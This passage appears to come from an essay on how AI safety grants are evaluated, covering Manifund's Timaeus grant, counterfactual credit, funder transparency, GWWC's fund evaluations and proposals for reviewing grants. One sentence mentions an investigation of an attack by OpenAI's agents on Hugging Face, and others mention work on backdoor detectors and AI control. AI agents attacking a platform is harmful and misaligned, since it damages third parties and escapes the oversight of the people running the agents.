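| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology | $37,000 | Good: other funders avoided the subject |
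| 2024 survey of AI safety research | $9,000 | Good: quick, and drew in other donors |
| Epoch AI, a new benchmark | $200,000 | Poor fit: confidential, and might speed up AI development |
| AI Frontiers, a site for articles on AI safety | $250,000 | Poor fit: the regrantor runs the organisation behind it |
| SaferAI, research on managing AI risk | $100,000 | Poor fit: possibly growing too fast |

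The three poor fits received $550,000, almost three times as much as the three favourites. Austin Chen of Manifund added that the poor fits weren't necessarily bad grants, only cases where another way of giving might have worked just as well. AI Frontiers had launched two weeks earlier, so there were hardly any results to judge. None of the six is a known failure, so readers can't tell from the review how often Manifund's grants fail.

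Dan Hendrycks, the regrantor behind the AI Frontiers grant, objected to its inclusion. He suggested that Manifund judge a similar, older grant for a test of hazardous knowledge called WMDP. A year later Manifund listed WMDP among its greatest successes, so a grant can apparently be a poor fit by Richardson's standards and still turn out well.

### Timaeus

In August 2023, four regrantors gave $143,200 to Jesse Hoogland and colleagues, who launched Timaeus two months later. Evan Hubinger, who had mentored Hoogland at MATS, gave the most. Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch gave the rest.

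The team wanted six months to test an idea called developmental interpretability. Neural networks may form parts of their internal structure in distinct steps during training, known as phase transitions, and researchers who can detect these steps may understand the finished model better. In its proposal on Manifund's site, the team measured its work in papers, but its goal was to find out whether the idea was worth pursuing. A well-supported negative answer would also have met that goal, although the team wrote that it expected a positive one.

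By early 2024 the team had produced several papers and a free software package, held a conference in Oxford, and given talks at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Timaeus (2024) notes that researchers had finished most or all of the work on the first two papers before the October launch, so the grant probably paid for little of that work.

Richardson concluded that the team had validated its central idea, but Timaeus's own account is more qualified. Its tools detected phase transitions in a very small model, but the changes in larger models were not necessarily sudden, and the team began to call them "developmental stages". Timaeus (2025) acknowledges that the research had not yet shown whether understanding these changes would make AI safer. The team also had an interest in a positive result, since a negative one would have made further funding harder to get.

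Outside opinion was favourable but limited. Adam Gleave, an informal adviser to Timaeus, praised how well the team worked, but he hadn't examined the research in depth and was somewhat sceptical of this kind of theory.

Later grants came from larger funders. Richardson puts the next one, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, at $500,000, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists $426,000, plus $29,400 through Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme with the same main donor. Coefficient Giving gave $3.5 million in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus merged with researchers from the British government's AI Security Institute to form Resolution, and Coefficient Giving awarded the new organisation $160 million, its largest AI safety grant. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $52 million of that depends on hiring and computing needs.

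### What an earlier start is worth

Richardson thought that Timaeus would probably have found its later funding without Manifund, but that Manifund helped it start several months sooner and with more financial security. The team had already applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed when it wrote its Manifund proposal. Lightspeed recommended $50,900 for a separate project on developmental interpretability, so the idea had other supporters. But Lightspeed gave Timaeus nothing in its first set of payments, perhaps because Manifund had already paid. Hoogland is "pretty sure" that Manifund's public support played a significant role in Timaeus winning its later grants.

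An evaluator can put the two possibilities, a later start and no start at all, into one formula:

value of the early grant = (1 − *q*) × *m* × *v* + *q* × *V*

Here *q* is the chance that nobody would have funded the project later, *m* is the number of months gained if somebody would have, *v* is the value of starting one month earlier, and *V* is the value of the whole project.

Take an invented project worth $1 million, where each month gained is worth $20,000. (That is close to what the Center for AI Safety's 20% annual discount implies, since a three-month delay would cost the project about 5% of its value.) If the grant brings the project forward by three months and there was a 10% chance of no later funding, it is worth

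0.9 × 3 × $20,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $154,000,

or about 15% of the project's value. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Chance of no later funding | Three months gained | Six months gained |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $79,000 | $138,000 |
| 10% | $154,000 | $208,000 |
| 30% | $342,000 | $384,000 |

If the grant let the project start three months earlier, the chance *q* that it would otherwise have received no later funding adds more to the grant's value than the head start does once *q* exceeds about 6%. In this example, an evaluator would therefore learn more by asking the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators what they would have recommended if Manifund had turned Timaeus down than by examining the grant's speed, which Manifund tends to emphasise.

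A project can also lose the time it gains from early funding. Manifund cites a forecast that the leading AI company will be only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research, and argues that starting a safety project three months earlier is therefore very valuable. That is true only if the project is still three months further along when AI research is automated. By early 2024 Timaeus was short of senior researchers, and a team delayed by hiring may lose months it gained from early funding.

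The value of the project should also exclude anything other researchers would have discovered without it. Timaeus later asked for $670,000 through Manifund for four further projects and received $80,680. In a closing report on this grant, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, that was franker than most grantees publish, Hoogland wrote that the team had not done one of the four projects and had not built the planned detector for backdoors (hidden triggers in a model). Someone else had independently completed a similar detector. Other researchers had also taken up some of the key ideas behind a third project, which made it less valuable to finish.

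### Why the funders' claims don't add up

MATS can also claim some credit for Timaeus, since Hoogland says it brought the research forward by more than a year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Timaeus three times as much as Manifund did in 2023, and Coefficient Giving has given far more since.

Suppose a project worth $1 million needs grants from two funders to succeed. Each funder can truthfully say that the $1 million would not exist without its grant, but their claims add up to $2 million. If either grant alone would have been enough, neither funder made a difference by itself, so their claims add up to zero, even though the project needed at least one of the grants.

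One solution is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each funder adds across every order in which the funders could have arrived. In both examples it credits each funder with $500,000, which adds up to the correct total. It is less useful for deciding whether to make the next grant, because that decision depends on what the other funder will do.

Timaeus might have found other funding if one of its regrantors had declined. Chen recalled a "game of chicken" among regrantors over Timaeus and Apollo Research, in which everybody thought the organisations were obviously good but nobody was sure who should pay. If another regrantor would have stepped in, each of the four regrantors made less difference than the size of their grant suggests.

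Richardson regards support from several regrantors as further evidence that a project is good, but that evidence is weaker when the regrantors share information. Kidd runs MATS, where Hubinger had mentored Hoogland, and Hubinger was advising Timaeus when it launched. *Who we'd like as regrantors*, Manifund's list of candidates for 2026, also counts the grant more than once, because it includes Timaeus among the good past grants of both Kidd and Abramovitch.

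A commenter on Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) suggested that a large funder that later supports a project should repay the small funder that backed it first. Small funders would then have less reason to wait for each other. But this would also reward them for predicting which projects Coefficient Giving was going to fund anyway, where their money makes the least difference beyond an earlier start.

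### A 53-fold return

In the same article, Manifund calculates what its grant would have earned if Timaeus had been a start-up. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million, and divides this by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023:

$32,000,000 / $599,700 ≈ 53

At that rate of return, Manifund's $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million budget of its regranting programme to date.

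Manifund considers 20% a conservative estimate of Timaeus's share of the credit, and four of Resolution's seven named founders came from Timaeus. However, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes the grant as support for an organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who came from the British institute, and doesn't mention Timaeus. If Timaeus's share is below about 14%, the stake is worth less than the programme's budget. Even at 20%, counting only the $108 million that is not conditional reduces the stake to about $5.2 million, almost exactly the budget.

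The calculation also leaves out dilution. When a start-up sells new shares, its earlier investors own a smaller part of it. Timaeus raised money again in 2024, 2025 and 2026. If the funders in each of those years had received 20% of the "shares", the return would be

53 × 0.8³ ≈ 27,

and Manifund's stake would be worth about $3.9 million. It covers the programme's budget only if each year's funders received no more than about 12%.

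Even a corrected return would measure later funding rather than research results. The $160 million is what Coefficient Giving will spend, so the calculation would still give 53 if Resolution discovered nothing. Coefficient Giving's grant does show that a well-informed funder expects a lot from the team. But the calculation credits Manifund's early grant with a full share of that expectation, although Richardson thought the later funding was probable anyway. If the early grant was responsible for only 15% of its share, as in the invented example, the $7.6 million becomes about $1.1 million.

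### A survey without its policy report

The 2024 survey of AI safety research is a smaller and more mixed case. In *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*, Leech (2024) offered donors a basic update for $8,000, a more careful one for $13,000, or a $17,000 version with a polished report for policymakers. Kidd and Neel Nanda gave $9,000 between them, other donors gave $12,000, and Open Philanthropy gave $5,000, for a total of $26,000.

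The survey appeared in December 2024, but the report for policymakers did not. Richardson said that Open Philanthropy had decided against funding the report and that the spare money was going towards the 2025 edition, in which a reader found titles of papers that didn't seem to exist. The 2024 survey received about half as many votes on LessWrong as the previous year's. Richardson found this somewhat disappointing but would still have made the grant. Nanda was less positive. When making the grant, Nanda doubted that much had changed since 2023 and chose to pay only for the basic version.

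Manifund can claim some credit for the extra money, because Open Philanthropy found the project through a Manifund post. But the survey might well have appeared without the regrantors. Leech and a collaborator had produced the 2023 edition without pay, and an Open Philanthropy staff member wrote that the new one was eligible for an existing RFP.

### When a few successes are enough

In its 2026 appeal to donors, Manifund takes a hits-based view of its grants and argues that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program." This is correct if the successes are large enough to pay for everything else:

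*V*₁ + *V*₂ + … + *V*ₖ > *b* × *C* + *H*

The left side is the total counterfactual value of the *k* known successes. On the right, *C* is the cost of the whole programme, *b* is the good each dollar would have done elsewhere, and *H* is the harm done by any of the grants. If one success is worth more than the right side, the programme was worthwhile even if every other grant achieved nothing.

Manifund's published total spending of $5.2 million seems to cover grants but not staff or the regrantors' time. The six successes in the appeal received about $741,000, or 14% of that. Manifund had asked an AI system to rank its past grants and chose these six from near the top. This is a reasonable way to find successes, but it doesn't show what the other 86% of the money achieved. Harmful grants affect the inequality, unlike grants that achieved nothing. Richardson worried that the Epoch AI benchmark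 might speed up dangerous AI development, and Manifund has not estimated the harm if it did.

The failures matter more to donors deciding whether to fund the next round, because a programme can have a large success by luck. If each of 201 projects had a 0.5% chance of becoming a large success, the chance of at least one would be about 63%. Donors would need to know whether Manifund's regrantors find successes more often than other funders making similar early grants, and they can't learn that from a list of successes.

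The counterfactual is also missing, and the largest successes aren't always the best evidence of what a grant changed. Manifund finds its $335,000 grant to Apollo Research less exciting because Apollo had already raised $2 million. The case for ChinaTalk is stronger. It was running on $35,000 a year, and the regrantor Joel Becker said philanthropists avoided work on China because of politics and their own lack of expertise. Becker also gave $7,200 to Rob Long, a researcher on AI consciousness, which paid for five weeks of research. Long founded Eleos AI a year later, and it has since raised more than $2 million and tested Anthropic's models for signs relevant to their welfare. Long might have founded it anyway, but Manifund can at least say that he would otherwise have spent those five weeks applying for jobs.

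## What funders publish, and Giving What We Can's attempt to evaluate them

Outsiders could check Manifund's claims about Timaeus because Manifund publishes its grants, the proposals behind them and often the regrantors' reasons. Most AI safety money comes from funders that publish less about individual grants.

The table compares six funders as of early December 2026. They include Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors and runs several funds, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. "None known" means that no such document is easy to find publicly, though the funder may have one.

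| Funder | Sums | Grant list | Reasons | Results | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Yearly totals for AI | Public, probably incomplete | Often a sentence or two | Selected successes; forecast scores for all causes combined | None known |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Totals for each round | Public | Purpose of each grant; general method | None known | None known |
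| Schmidt Sciences | Programme totals | Funded projects | General selection criteria | None known for the programme | None known |
| Longview Philanthropy | Yearly total | Public fund only | Public fund only | Reports to large donors | Public fund, in 2023 |
| Manifund | Every grant | Public | Regrantors' comments on many grants | Some grantees' reports; a staff review of six grants | None known |
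| OpenAI Foundation | Pledges and programme totals | Some programmes | Aims of each programme | None known | None known |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is open about where its money goes. Longterm Wiki, an aggregator, keeps a copy of the fund's grant list, which gives each grant's round, recipient, amount and purpose but has no column for results. In 2025 the fund recommended about $34.3 million, of which $18.9 million was for applicants outside its separate fairness and freedom tracks. Its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* gives September 2026 as the expected date for announcing the main results of the next round, but the fund doesn't seem to have announced them yet.

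Schmidt Sciences gave about $10 million to 27 AI safety projects in 2025. Anyone who wants to know what its grants achieved has to look for papers that list it in their acknowledgements, such as CVE-Bench.

In *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, the OpenAI Foundation promises at least $1 billion over a year, but that covers medical research and the economic effects of AI as well as "AI resilience". Zaremba introduced the resilience programme in 2026 in *Resilience in the age of AI*. The foundation's first large set of grants, $40.5 million in December 2025, went to 208 American community organisations and had little to do with safety research. Its programmes are so new that there may not be much to report yet.

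### Reports for large donors

Longview Philanthropy collects much of the information an outside evaluator would want. According to Longview's *Grantmaking*, each recommendation to a donor includes the best case against the grant, numerical predictions and a plan for monitoring progress. At later check-ins, staff ask whether the grant has made the world better, how it has performed against expectations and whether they would make it again.

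Longview Philanthropy offers reports on grant outcomes to people who give more than $1 million a year (*Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*). Its private Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, and people considering a gift of more than $100,000 can ask for the fund's first report (Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*).

Longview also had a public fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF), which published annual reports. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports that the fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025, roughly 3% of the more than $50 million that Longview directed that year.

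To protect its independence, Longview Philanthropy refuses donations from leading AI companies and their founders. The OpenAI Foundation is closer to the industry. But Longview isn't independent of the field's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, which gave it about $16 million in general support in October 2024. Praise from either Longview or Open Philanthropy for the other is therefore weaker evidence than praise from an outsider.

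### Coefficient Giving's larger and faster grants

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. In March, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, had warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because staff might put their time into new organisations that could absorb more money later.

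A few large grants account for much of the increase. Besides $160 million for Resolution, Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. If all of this counts towards 2026, these three organisations will receive about 30% of the expected billion. Some of the money depends on conditions, and much of it will pay for work in later years, so the billion does not measure research done in 2026.

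Coefficient Giving has also shortened its investigations. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. In one case, staff took 12 days from their first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to approve $10 million to help him set up an institute. The institute is meant to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

Faster decisions can do more good even if they are less accurate. Suppose a team used to make 20 grants a year, of which 12 were good, and now makes 40, of which 20 are good. The change has added eight good grants and 12 bad ones. If a good grant gains *G* on average and a bad one loses *L*, counting both wasted money and harm, the change is worthwhile when

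8*G* > 12*L*, or *L* < 0.67*G*.

The change is easy to justify if most bad grants only waste money, but harder if they speed up dangerous AI development. Coefficient Giving says it has cut steps especially for grants that are clearly good enough, so its accuracy may not have fallen much. It hasn't published a comparison of grants made before and after the change, and it is too early for a good one.

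### Why the totals for 2025 differ

Several figures for Coefficient Giving's AI grants are in circulation, and they measure different things:

| What the count covers | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety team | $46 million | $157 million |
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million |
| Outsider's tally of grants in two public lists | – | About $400 million |

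The first row comes from Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Giving more than tripled in a year by this narrower count and roughly doubled by the wider one. If the wider count includes all of the narrower one, giving outside technical safety grew by about 59%, from $122 million to $194 million. Using the first row to describe Coefficient Giving's whole AI programme would therefore exaggerate its growth and understate its size.

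The tally of about $400 million combines the public list for AI with another for catastrophic risks in general. It probably includes AI policy grants, which the description of the $351 million doesn't mention, and some work that isn't only about AI. But it contains only 226 grants, and the technical team alone made more than 200 in 2025, so the lists may be missing many small grants. The lists can also lag behind grant decisions, which is partly why an outsider searching in late 2024 found only $28 million of that year's $46 million in technical grants.

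These figures differ from the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed in 2025 to all its causes, including global health and farm animal welfare.

### What Coefficient Giving reports about results

In the March letter, Berger summarised the organisation's biggest successes. For global health, the summary gives a figure of more than 100,000 lives saved. For AI, it describes early support for people and organisations that went on to do "field-defining work". That may well be true, but readers can't check it as they could an estimate of lives saved.

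The main AI example is MATS. Coefficient Giving first funded the programme in 2019, with a $250,000 grant, when it was some Stanford students' side project. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff. Berger, whose wife joined MATS as a research manager in December 2025, also cites the programme's own figure for alumni employment.

Coefficient Giving backed MATS before its success was obvious, but this example, like Manifund's list of successes, doesn't show how often such early grants work.

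Coefficient Giving's later update on its AI and biosecurity work is mostly about money and speed. It uses the sums as a proxy for how many promising opportunities staff are finding, which measures expectations rather than results. The update mentions a few achievements, including Redwood's early work on AI control and the part Redwood's chief scientist played in an independent investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It doesn't estimate how much these achievements depended on Coefficient Giving's money.

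Grant pages contain even less. Open Philanthropy used two sentences to describe the size and purpose of a grant of about $770,000 to Longview for AI policy work with the OECD. Someone reading the page years later can't tell whether the project produced a policy or whether any government adopted one.

### Giving What We Can's 2023 evaluations

Small donors can't investigate these funders themselves, so some rely on Giving What We Can (GWWC), which asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Its roughly 20,000 donors and pledgers record more than $80 million in donations a year, according to *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation*. GWWC used to choose which funds to recommend largely by their reputation and stated approach, but in 2023 it began to evaluate them.

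Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* covers six organisations that make grants or recommend charities. Two of the evaluations, of the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's public fund, were about catastrophic risks. The researchers had about ten working days for each organisation, and planning and correspondence took up much of that. They recommended both funds and decided to split the money in their own Risks and Resilience Fund equally between the two.

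Giving What We Can thought the Long-Term Future Fund had strong applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and plenty of room for more money. But it also thought the fund's managers needed to record more and better reasons for their grants and to answer applicants faster. It attributed both problems mainly to a growing number of applications that the fund didn't have the staff to handle.

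The evaluation of Longview's fund was more favourable about process. Townsend (2023) explains in *Evaluation report* that the researchers saw at least partial information on every grant the fund had made, and some or all of the reasoning behind six of Longview's other grants or investigations. For one technical grant, Longview had consulted two well-qualified advisers and made later funding depend on the first year's performance. Townsend found no important gaps in the reasoning, but had to take most of the key premises on trust from Longview and its advisers, and so probably couldn't have known if the advisers were wrong.

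The report describes one check of a grant's results in detail. Longview made the grant several years earlier and wrote down forecasts for the grantee. It followed up twice but didn't comprehensively check the forecasts, so Townsend compared them with public information and found that the grantee had done at least as well as forecast. This is better evidence than a well-run process alone, but it concerns a single grant that wasn't from the public fund, and it doesn't show what would have happened without the money.

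Townsend found Longview's standards uneven. Staff made forecasts for some grants and not others, and by 2023 they checked old forecasts only when a grant came up for renewal. Longview also had no fixed measure of a grant's benefit and no minimum score for funding. Longview said it made few enough grants to rank them against each other, and that maintaining a scoring system would take time away from finding and investigating projects. Townsend thought this might be the right decision.

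### Conflicts of interest and a relative standard

Giving What We Can had a conflict of interest in evaluating Longview's fund. It had proposed the fund in 2022, asked Longview to manage it, and written its launch announcement and grant reports. The two organisations were also part of the same legal group, Effective Ventures. Giving What We Can gave up its role in the fund's communications partway through the evaluation and disclosed all of this.

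The researchers also lacked deep expertise in catastrophic risks and saw only one grant that Longview had thoroughly considered but not funded. This makes it hard to judge how well Longview selects projects, since good selection requires rejecting weak projects as well as finding strong ones.

The evaluators also could not judge Longview's fund only by its own grants, because Longview acknowledged that many of these projects would have found money elsewhere, including from the donors it advises. The value of a donation therefore depended partly on how well Longview coordinated with other funders. Townsend saw many signs of coordination but did not check any example in detail.

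Giving What We Can didn't conclude that either fund had reduced the risk of a catastrophe. It had planned to ask whether a fund reliably supported the most cost-effective projects, but outside reviewers objected that no fund could show that it did. It settled for recommending funds when it knew of no clearly better alternative. Few alternatives were open to ordinary donors, and Giving What We Can had not yet evaluated one of the main ones, a fund run by Founders Pledge.

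This standard can favour funds that make fewer checkable claims, since a fund that makes no cost-effectiveness calculations can't have errors in them. One forum reader noticed that Giving What We Can had declined to fully recommend a global health fund after finding errors in its calculations, yet recommended the two catastrophic-risk funds despite much greater uncertainty. Townsend, who had left Giving What We Can by then, replied that donors who are very worried about AI would still want to support these funds, even if the funds' own evaluations of grants were weaker than those in global health. That is a reasonable basis for a recommendation, but a donor who sees both kinds of fund labelled "recommended" could easily assume that the evidence is equally good.

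### One fund out of eight

Giving What We Can ran further evaluations in 2024 and 2025. Its *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* page covers only global health, but a companion announcement named both catastrophic-risk funds among the next priorities. Both funds announced their closure before a second evaluation could take place. Longview Philanthropy explained in *Emerging Challenges Fund* that it was better placed to advise major donors than to give a public fund covering several causes the sustained attention it needs. The fund had granted more than $3.5 million since August 2022.

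The 2023 verdicts had by then guided the Risks and Resilience Fund for almost three years. In 2026 Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements, but only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, which doesn't fund AI safety research, was available and ready for evaluation. Giving What We Can hoped to have the results by December 2026, but they don't seem to have appeared by 5 December. It didn't give the other seven funders' reasons, so we can't tell how many were unwilling to be evaluated and how many were too new or too busy.

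Donations that reached the Risks and Resilience Fund before October 2026 were still due to go to the two closing funds. Giving What We Can will hold at least part of the later donations until it completes more evaluations in early 2027, because it would rather wait than choose with less information. If no fund passes, Giving What We Can's staff expect to choose projects themselves with expert advice.

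The Transformative AI Fund has agreed to take part in 2027, when it will have been running for only about six months. Sempere waited at least two years before grading the old fund's grants and still found very little information on a quarter of them, so the new evaluation will again have to rely mostly on process. According to EA Funds' page on the donation platform, Giving What We Can regards the old fund's decision to transfer roughly $1 million to the new one as a positive sign. The old managers know the new team's plans well, but they were also giving the money to their own organisation's successor fund.

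Outside evaluation has changed at least one funder's behaviour, though in animal welfare rather than AI safety. Giving What We Can's 2023 evaluation judged Animal Charity Evaluators' grants programme slightly weaker than a rival fund. In a reply to *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators*, Animal Charity Evaluators reported that it had adjusted the programme after reflecting on the 2023 evaluation. The programme met Giving What We Can's standard in 2024.

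No comparable evaluation seems to exist for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest AI safety funder. The two funds that Giving What We Can evaluated have granted less than $40 million in total, about a ninth of what Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026. Giving What We Can chooses funds partly by where its own donors give, and in 2023 it didn't think ordinary donors could give through Open Philanthropy. Its method therefore leaves out most of the money in the field.

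### Why funders publish little

Some funders want to protect grantees, as Open Philanthropy did when it left project names out of its 2017 review. Grantees might also stop telling a funder about their problems if they expected the funder to publish them.

These worries are much weaker for an organisation with $160 million, a professional staff and considerable influence over the field. A funder could report on each of its largest grants and give only totals for grants to individuals. Prieto's analysis of Open Philanthropy's forecasts shows that totals can be informative even when no one is named.

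Longview gives a different reason for keeping reports private. It sends them only to donors so that its private funds can support confidential projects and riskier, more ambitious ones. Some policy work would be harder if everyone knew who was paying for it. But a funder can keep a grant secret and still publish how much of its portfolio is confidential and how the rest has performed. It can also let an outsider read the private files, as Longview did in 2023, though readers then have to trust the outsider. Before sharing the files, Longview removed some sensitive details, including its calculation of how much to give in one case.

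Lack of staff time is the most common practical objection. Coefficient Giving describes staff time as the main limit on its impact, so a grantmaker who writes about old grants is not making new ones. The size of this cost is easy to estimate roughly. If about 70 staff work on AI safety grants, as one outside estimate suggests, each accounts for about $14 million of a $1 billion budget. Spending ten working days on each of the ten largest grants would take 100 days, a little less than half of one person's working year. In the worst case, about $6.5 million of new grants would go out a year late. If a year's delay costs 20% of their value, as in the Center for AI Safety's model, the loss is

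0.2 × $6.5 million = $1.3 million,

or 0.13% of the budget. The review would pay for itself if it made the next $1 billion just 0.13% more valuable. If ten days per grant is too short and the review takes ten times as long, the threshold rises to 1.3%, which still seems low. But a review that leads to no different decisions would be a pure loss, and staff who already know their grantees well may learn little from it.

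Funders may already have done most of the work of evaluating some grants. Coefficient Giving has unpublished investigations of MATS, and Longview writes outcome reports for its large donors. The extra work of publishing these would mainly be removing sensitive details and dealing with complaints.

Urgency is a stronger objection. Coefficient Giving thinks that AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years, and that money grantees receive now is worth more than money in two years. If that is right, there will be few future grants to improve, and a careful review that takes three years could arrive too late to affect any of them.

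A quick review could still be in time to inform funding decisions. Coefficient Giving expects to commit almost three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, so even modest lessons from one year's grants can affect much more money in the next. It also expects many new donors, who will need a way to choose between organisations. Results published in 2027 could help these donors even if Coefficient Giving's own staff already know the findings.

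Coefficient Giving is also spending faster in global health, but there it can rely on GiveWell's published analysis. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced commitments totalling $4.5 billion from 2026 to 2028 and praised GiveWell's nearly two decades of careful work. This shows that a funder can move quickly and still rely on published evidence if someone has already done the analysis. Equally good analysis may not be possible in AI safety, which has no equivalent evaluator and whose results are much harder to measure.

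Publishing more would help donors only if the reports included bad news. Almost every time Townsend could see the internal reasoning for a grant from Longview's public fund, it included possible downsides or the case against the grant. The public reports left these out. Townsend blamed Giving What We Can, which had written those reports, and thought the Long-Term Future Fund's reports contained less information but were more even-handed.

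## Proposals for reviewing programmes after they end

Giving What We Can looked mainly at how two funds chose their grants. Others have proposed ways to find out what grants achieved, from a form for every grantee to a market in finished projects. AI safety funders have tried very few of these, so most of the evidence on how well they work comes from other fields and from calculations.

### Questionnaires, audits and paid evaluators

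One of the cheapest proposals came up in the 2024 argument over the Long-Term Future Fund's video game grant. A commenter suggested that the fund automatically email every grantee a form showing what they had promised and asking how much they had achieved, then have a person check a random sample of the answers. Another commenter doubted that self-assessments could be made trustworthy and preferred even a cursory check by an outsider, which might record only whether each project had taken place.

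Random checks keep people honest only if they have something to lose. If the fund audits a share *a* of the forms, exaggerating doesn't pay when

*a* × loss if caught > (1 − *a*) × gain if not caught

If the fund audits one form in ten, the loss from being caught misreporting has to be more than nine times the gain from getting away with it to deter grantees. A grantee who hopes for another grant could lose a lot, but someone with a one-off grant could lose very little, since the fund was reluctant to reclaim money for poor progress. It is also much easier to confirm that a workshop took place than that it changed anyone's research.

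For the video game, one commenter wanted evidence that the developer had worked full-time for roughly 0.4 to 0.5 years in return for the $100,000. Such evidence would protect donors from people who take the money and do nothing, but not from people who work honestly on a bad idea.

Someone had proposed independent audits earlier, in 2019, after a reader publicly criticised one of the fund's rounds. The proposal was to pay for regular audits, much as companies maintain internal audit departments. Grantmakers who expect scrutiny are likely to decide more carefully, so some of the benefit would come before any audit took place. A commenter pointed out that an audit just after the money goes out is too late to stop a bad grant and too early to see results.

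In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a large donor to long-term causes, offered to pay for retrospective evaluations of grants made by the fund itself, its regrantors and other funders. It wanted to score grantmakers' track records so that the field could reward good judgement. One reader worried that a candid evaluation could embarrass projects designed to win over decision-makers. The fund ended when FTX collapsed later that year.

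One commenter in the 2024 discussion thought that 2% to 8% of a funder's budget was probably a reasonable amount to spend on reviews. Another calculated that a fund giving away $1 million a year would have $60,000 for reviews if it set aside 2% for three years. This second commenter thought that would be enough for a competent person to spend four to six months reviewing the grants from those years.

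A fixed percentage works badly across funders of different sizes. For Manifund's average grant of $15,000, 2% is $300, which pays for a few hours' work. For the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026, the suggested range is $20 million to $80 million, far more than a review of its largest grants would need. Reviewing a $10 million grant doesn't take a thousand times as long as reviewing a $10,000 one, so small grants need a higher percentage to be reviewed in the same depth.

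Outside evaluators are not necessarily independent of the funder who pays them. An evaluator who hopes for more work from the same funder has a reason to be kind, and the funder can leave an unwelcome report unpublished. A contract could require publication whatever the verdict and limit what the funder may remove. The commenter who costed the 2% review also wanted funders to label their hits-based grants in advance, so that nobody could decide afterwards that a failed grant had been a long shot. Scored forecasts record a grant's expected chance of success more precisely than such labels do.

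### The ACX Grants follow-up

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has carried out something close to the questionnaire proposal. His programme, ACX Grants, funds science, policy and animal welfare as well as some AI safety work. He asked grantees from the 2021 and 2024 rounds for news and published an entry on every grant in *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (2025). The 73 entries cover about $3 million in grants.

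Alexander had no new reply for 17 of them (23%). These were 13 of the 40 in the older round and 4 of the 33 in the newer one, so a funder that waits longer for results may also lose touch with more grantees. But earlier updates or public traces gave at least some information on 14 of the 17. Four other entries give little detail because of confidentiality, and two grantees had returned the money.

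Nine of the entries have results related to AI safety:

| Original grant | What had happened by 2025 |
|---|---|
| Software to check the design of drug trials | Team switched to AI safety research |
| Help for someone seeking a professorship | Got the post and leads AI safety research |
| Lobbying in Australia (two grants) | Gave evidence on AI safety to the Senate |
| A political career | Lost the election; works at an AI policy think tank |
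| Help to start in AI safety research | No reply; runs a university AI safety group |
| Fellowship for journalists covering AI | No reply; first seven fellows had finished |
| Workshop on AI safety | Took place |
| Apart Research, which trains researchers | No reply; publishes its own figures |

The drug-trial software and the political career show that it is difficult to grade grants against their original purpose. An evaluator who did so would probably mark both as failures, while one who valued any move into AI safety might count both as successes. Alexander approves of such moves but still wondered what the drug-trial project might have achieved. The entry doesn't establish whether either person would have moved into AI safety without the grant.

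Reviewers can know exactly what happened and still be unsure whether a grant succeeded. One grant supported a campaign for a new voting system in Seattle. The city council put a rival system on the ballot, perhaps to prevent any reform, and the rival system unexpectedly won. Alexander could not decide whether this made the grant a success.

Alexander was most impressed by the lobbying organisations, and thought the Australian group's work had gone a substantial way towards repaying the cost of the whole programme, but suspected that lobbyists are simply better than scientists at sounding successful. This is a serious problem for any questionnaire, because it can lead a funder to favour the kinds of grantee who write the best updates. Alexander was least sure about the science grants, because although the papers were easy to find, it was hard to tell whether they had changed anything.

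Alexander also made a rough estimate of the programme's total value, intended only as a sanity check. He valued the start-ups among the grantees at about $50 million. Very early investors usually get around 5%, so a similar stake would be worth $2.5 million. About a fifth of the grants had gone to would-be start-ups, so if the charitable grants did equally well, they would be worth another $10 million, and the total would be about four times the programme's cost. However, one company accounts for much of the start-up value, and there is no evidence that the charitable grants did as well.

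The follow-up at least came out early enough to inform the decision on another round, which Alexander was leaning towards at the time. He later held one, and *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that 42 of 654 applicants won grants.

### How an outside panel gathers evidence

Alexander ran the programme and judged it mostly from public information and the grantees' own accounts. An outside panel can avoid that conflict of interest and, if the funder cooperates, see much more evidence. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) shows how such a panel can work. Congress ordered the review of ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds risky energy research.

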